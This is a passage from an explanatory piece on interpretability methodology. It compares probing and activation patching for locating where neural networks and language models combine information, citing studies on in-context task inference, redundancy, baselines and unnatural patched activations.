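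In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied how language models infer a task from examples in the prompt, such as "cat" followed by "CAT". They gave Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model, five examples of one of eight tasks. From layer 4 onwards, a simple classifier identified the task with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of the examples. This doesn't show that the model combined information from several examples, since the last example usually reveals the task by itself.

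They then replaced activations with averages from ten prompts for a different task and checked whether the model switched to it. Replacing the activation at the last example token never worked, at any layer. Replacing the activations at all the example tokens in layer 8 made the model switch from repeating a word to capitalising it in 96% of cases. Replacing random groups of the examples' output tokens, for three pairs of tasks that transferred well, gave these results:

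| Output tokens replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model switched task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Redundancy is a more likely explanation for the sharp rise than Cheng and Zhang's inference that every output position contributes necessary information. When they erased the activation at the last example token or added noise to it, the model still performed the task perfectly. If ten tokens encode the old task, changing one to encode a new task leaves nine that still encode the old one.

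The method also worked for only some tasks. The success rate averaged 16.7% over all 56 pairs and reached 50% for only seven. Adding a full stop to the capitalised answers prevented transfer between two otherwise identical tasks, so the activations may encode the form of the answer more than the task.

The study also tested only a few single positions, apparently not including the prompt's final token, where the model begins its answer. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector from certain attention heads at that token. Adding it at the final token of a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. So changing a single position can be enough if it is the right position and the prompt has no examples of another task.

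### Widening the set step by step

We can answer the objection by testing larger groups of positions and checking, at each group size, how well the probe could do if the regions were encoded separately. It helps to begin with groups that lie within one region. If the network has not combined information across regions, the positions in such a group depend only on that region, so even a powerful probe cannot exceed the one-region ceiling.

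Suppose the network compares the lamps and writes the result weakly at 400 positions in and around the right lamp. Each position's value along some direction is +0.1 for "same" or −0.1 for "different", plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. Averaging $n$ positions divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so a probe can be right with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last row adds the left lamp's position and uses a probe with a hidden layer, which can decode each lamp with 95% accuracy.

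| Positions the probe reads | Intact network | Separate-region baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 near the right lamp | 54% | 50% |
| 25 near the right lamp | 69% | 50% |
| 100 near the right lamp | 84% | 50% |
| 400 near the right lamp | 98% | 50% |
| The same 400 and the left lamp | at least 98% | 90.5% |

With 200 test images, a researcher couldn't distinguish the single position's 54% from chance. The result is clear in the larger groups. In the last row, the probe can compare the lamps itself, so the baseline jumps and the gap shrinks from 48 points to about 8 or 9, even though the network is the same. The researcher therefore has to rerun the baseline whenever the group grows.

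Patching larger groups has the same problem. If the group includes the region that differs between the two runs, the patch may just insert that region's content for later layers to combine. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) patched the largest possible groups, whole layers, in a model for tabular data and recovered about 100% of the output at every depth. Any network that computes each layer from the previous one would give this result, because the later layers receive exactly what they received in the other run. So this result is not evidence of a highly distributed representation, as they took it to be.

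Patching a large group of tokens can still be informative if the researcher changes only one component or looks for the layer where the effect ends. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), patching the output of layer 18's attention had no visible effect at one token but a clear effect at all 34. *Counting Circuits* (2026) patched all the image tokens of a vision-language model that counts dots. The effect was strong in early layers, as expected, because those tokens contain the whole image. From layer 15 it dropped sharply, while the effect of patching the prompt's last token grew and peaked at layer 23, which shows in which layers the model moved the information.

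Cheng and Zhang's successful patch covered all five examples, so it doesn't show that the model had combined them by layer 8. A suitable baseline would take each example's activations from a separate prompt in which the other examples illustrate unrelated tasks. If patching in all five sets of activations together worked equally well, later layers could have done all the combining.

Wang and colleagues ran a related test on Gemma-2-2B by blocking attention between examples. With or without the block, the vector at the final token was close to a weighted sum of the vectors obtained from each example alone, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Much of the combining therefore seems to happen at the final token by simple addition, as in a pooled probe. Some information does pass between the examples, as *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) had found in the same model. When some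 examples fit several tasks, this information shifts the final token's attention towards the examples that identify the task.

### Decodable at every layer, influential at a few

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, to distinguish two kinds of text problem: following directions and evaluating logical expressions. Accuracy was 100% at all 32 layers, so the probe curve contains no information about location. As they point out, the tasks can be told apart by their vocabulary, with words such as "left" in one and "True" in the other.

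They then removed a single direction $v$ from the activations, one layer at a time, by replacing each $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$. This direction separates the model's average text token from its average image token. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the directions task by 27.6 points. The loss was about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, at most 6 points at layers before 5, and zero at layer 20. Removing the direction at layer 5 raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points, so it hadn't damaged the model's answers in general.

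The influence of this direction is clearly concentrated around layer 5, but it is less clear what the direction does. Accuracy on the directions task fell from 42.0% to 14.4%, while guessing should give about 50% because the questions are yes-or-no. The change may therefore have stopped the model from giving valid answers, whether or not it also harmed the model's spatial reasoning.

### Unnatural activations and backup copies

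Patching can put the network into a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a network's activations for one class consist of two numbers and always lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Copying a whole activation avoids this problem, but the copy may still conflict with its new surroundings. In the counting experiments, for instance, one patch carried evidence of a second object that the rest of the image didn't contain.

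Such a mismatch is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. But Grant and colleagues show in constructed examples that the mismatch can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which may then produce the answer the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how common this is in practice, and cites evidence that side effects grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations. It is therefore safer to use pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible. As a control, researchers can also copy an activation from another input with the same answer, which should leave the output unchanged.

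Redundancy causes the opposite error by hiding a real effect. Suppose a network stores at three positions whether the lamps match, and its answer follows the majority. A probe decodes the result perfectly at each position. Patching any one position never changes the answer, but patching any two always does. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 19 positions have 524,287 possible groups. It is more practical to patch all the positions in a region together, then leave out a few at a time to find how many the effect requires.
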